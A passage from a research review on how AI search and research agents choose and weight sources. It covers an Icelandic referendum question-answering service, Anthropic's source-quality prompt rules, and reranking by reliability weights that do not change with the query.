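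The evidence for a difference in coverage is stronger. Of the 179 questions that reviewers assessed in both modes, 82 were answered only with the web and eight only with the curated collection. Much of the collection's weakness comes from the age of its articles. Among answers that addressed the question, those from the collection were at least as good as those from the web. Reviewers considered 87% of the collection answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers. However, the questions in those two groups differ, and the ones the collection could answer may have been easier.

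Web answers addressed the question about as often with a flagged source (90%) as without one (93%). Out of 100 questions, the web would address roughly 60 with no flagged source and 31 with at least one, while the collection would address 48 or 49. The web gives more acceptable answers, but a reader can't easily tell the 60 from the 31. The collection's failures are easier to notice, because 87% of its answers that failed to address the question included a statement that the material was insufficient. For a public service before a referendum, these warnings may matter more than the extra answers.

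For several web answers, reviewers noticed that the service's own collection had a better article. The researchers had deliberately left that collection off the web mode's list of recommended sites, and they suggest adding it. They also suggest having a model check each cited page against explicit criteria while the service prepares an answer, using the reviewers' flags to test it. Neither idea has been tried on this service.

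### Source rules in developers' prompts

Many developers tell the agent which sources to prefer. Anthropic did this for Claude's Research feature, according to its engineering post of 13 June 2025, *How we built our multi-agent research system* (quoted in Simon Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*). Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms tuned for search engines over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts, which it said "helped resolve this issue".

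The observation is valuable because it comes from people testing a real product, but the passage reports an improvement without counting content farms before or after the change. The observation also complicates the usual ranking of sources, because Anthropic lists personal blogs among the good sources its agents overlooked. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give every blog a weight of 0.50, and the Icelandic service told its model to avoid blogs.

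*REDSearcher* (2026), a search agent, uses a more conventional rule. Its published prompt contains instructions to prefer reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation and high-quality journalism, and to point out where sources disagree. These instructions are sensible, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether the model follows them.

Einarsson and colleagues ran their questions with and without the part of the prompt that lists trusted sites. Listed sites received 21% of the citations with the list and 12% without it. Even with the list, about four in five citations went to other sites, though not all of those were bad, since a site can be trustworthy without being listed.

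Other details of the setup seem to matter at least as much. In the answers prepared for expert review, the web mode never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the prompt experiment, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. Both tests used the same model, questions and search tool, but the experiment collected citations in a structured format and ran at a slightly different time. A rule that works in one version of an agent may therefore need retesting after a seemingly minor technical change.

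The Icelandic result doesn't refute Anthropic's account, because the two systems used different models and advice on how to recognise a content farm may work better than a list of names. However, Dong and colleagues' warning failed, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic later recommended checking that an agent's sources are authoritative and not merely the first ones it found. The quoted passage doesn't include that measurement.

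### Whether filters adjust to a changed request

The reranking formula multiplies a source's similarity to the query by a reliability weight that is the same for every query. Suppose the user in the supplement conversation now asks what the magnesium blend costs. The shop's page is the best source for its own price. With a similarity of 0.95, it scores 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33, while the clinical guideline, with a similarity of 0.40, scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The guideline still ranks first, even though it contains no prices.

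A record built from user feedback has the same weakness. A shop that has always given correct prices would earn a good score, and that score would still count in its favour when a user asked about kidney disease.

Filters that do respond to the request may still ignore credibility. The research agent in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to select results by their titles, snippets and relevance to the query, then to keep only the pages that seem useful. The selection changes with the query, but the seller's page could pass both steps because it is relevant and seems to answer the question.

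One remedy would be to make the weight depend on the current topic t as well as the source s, written λ(s, t). Seo and colleagues' suitability table does this for scoring citations. In Anthropic's guidance, what counts as "well-sourced" likewise depends on the task, with different standards for a market scan and a scientific report. However, an agent that misread the topic of a request would also apply the wrong weights.

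Filtering new search results also leaves earlier pages in the context. The agent would have to reassess those pages and any conclusions it drew from them, and none of the methods above does this.

In Sharma and Suchdev's study, the closest evidence on changing requests, agents used much the same sources whatever priority the user stated. The runs were separate and included no added filter. A direct test would ask an agent about prices, then about safety in kidney disease, and compare its sources with those of an agent asked only about safety.
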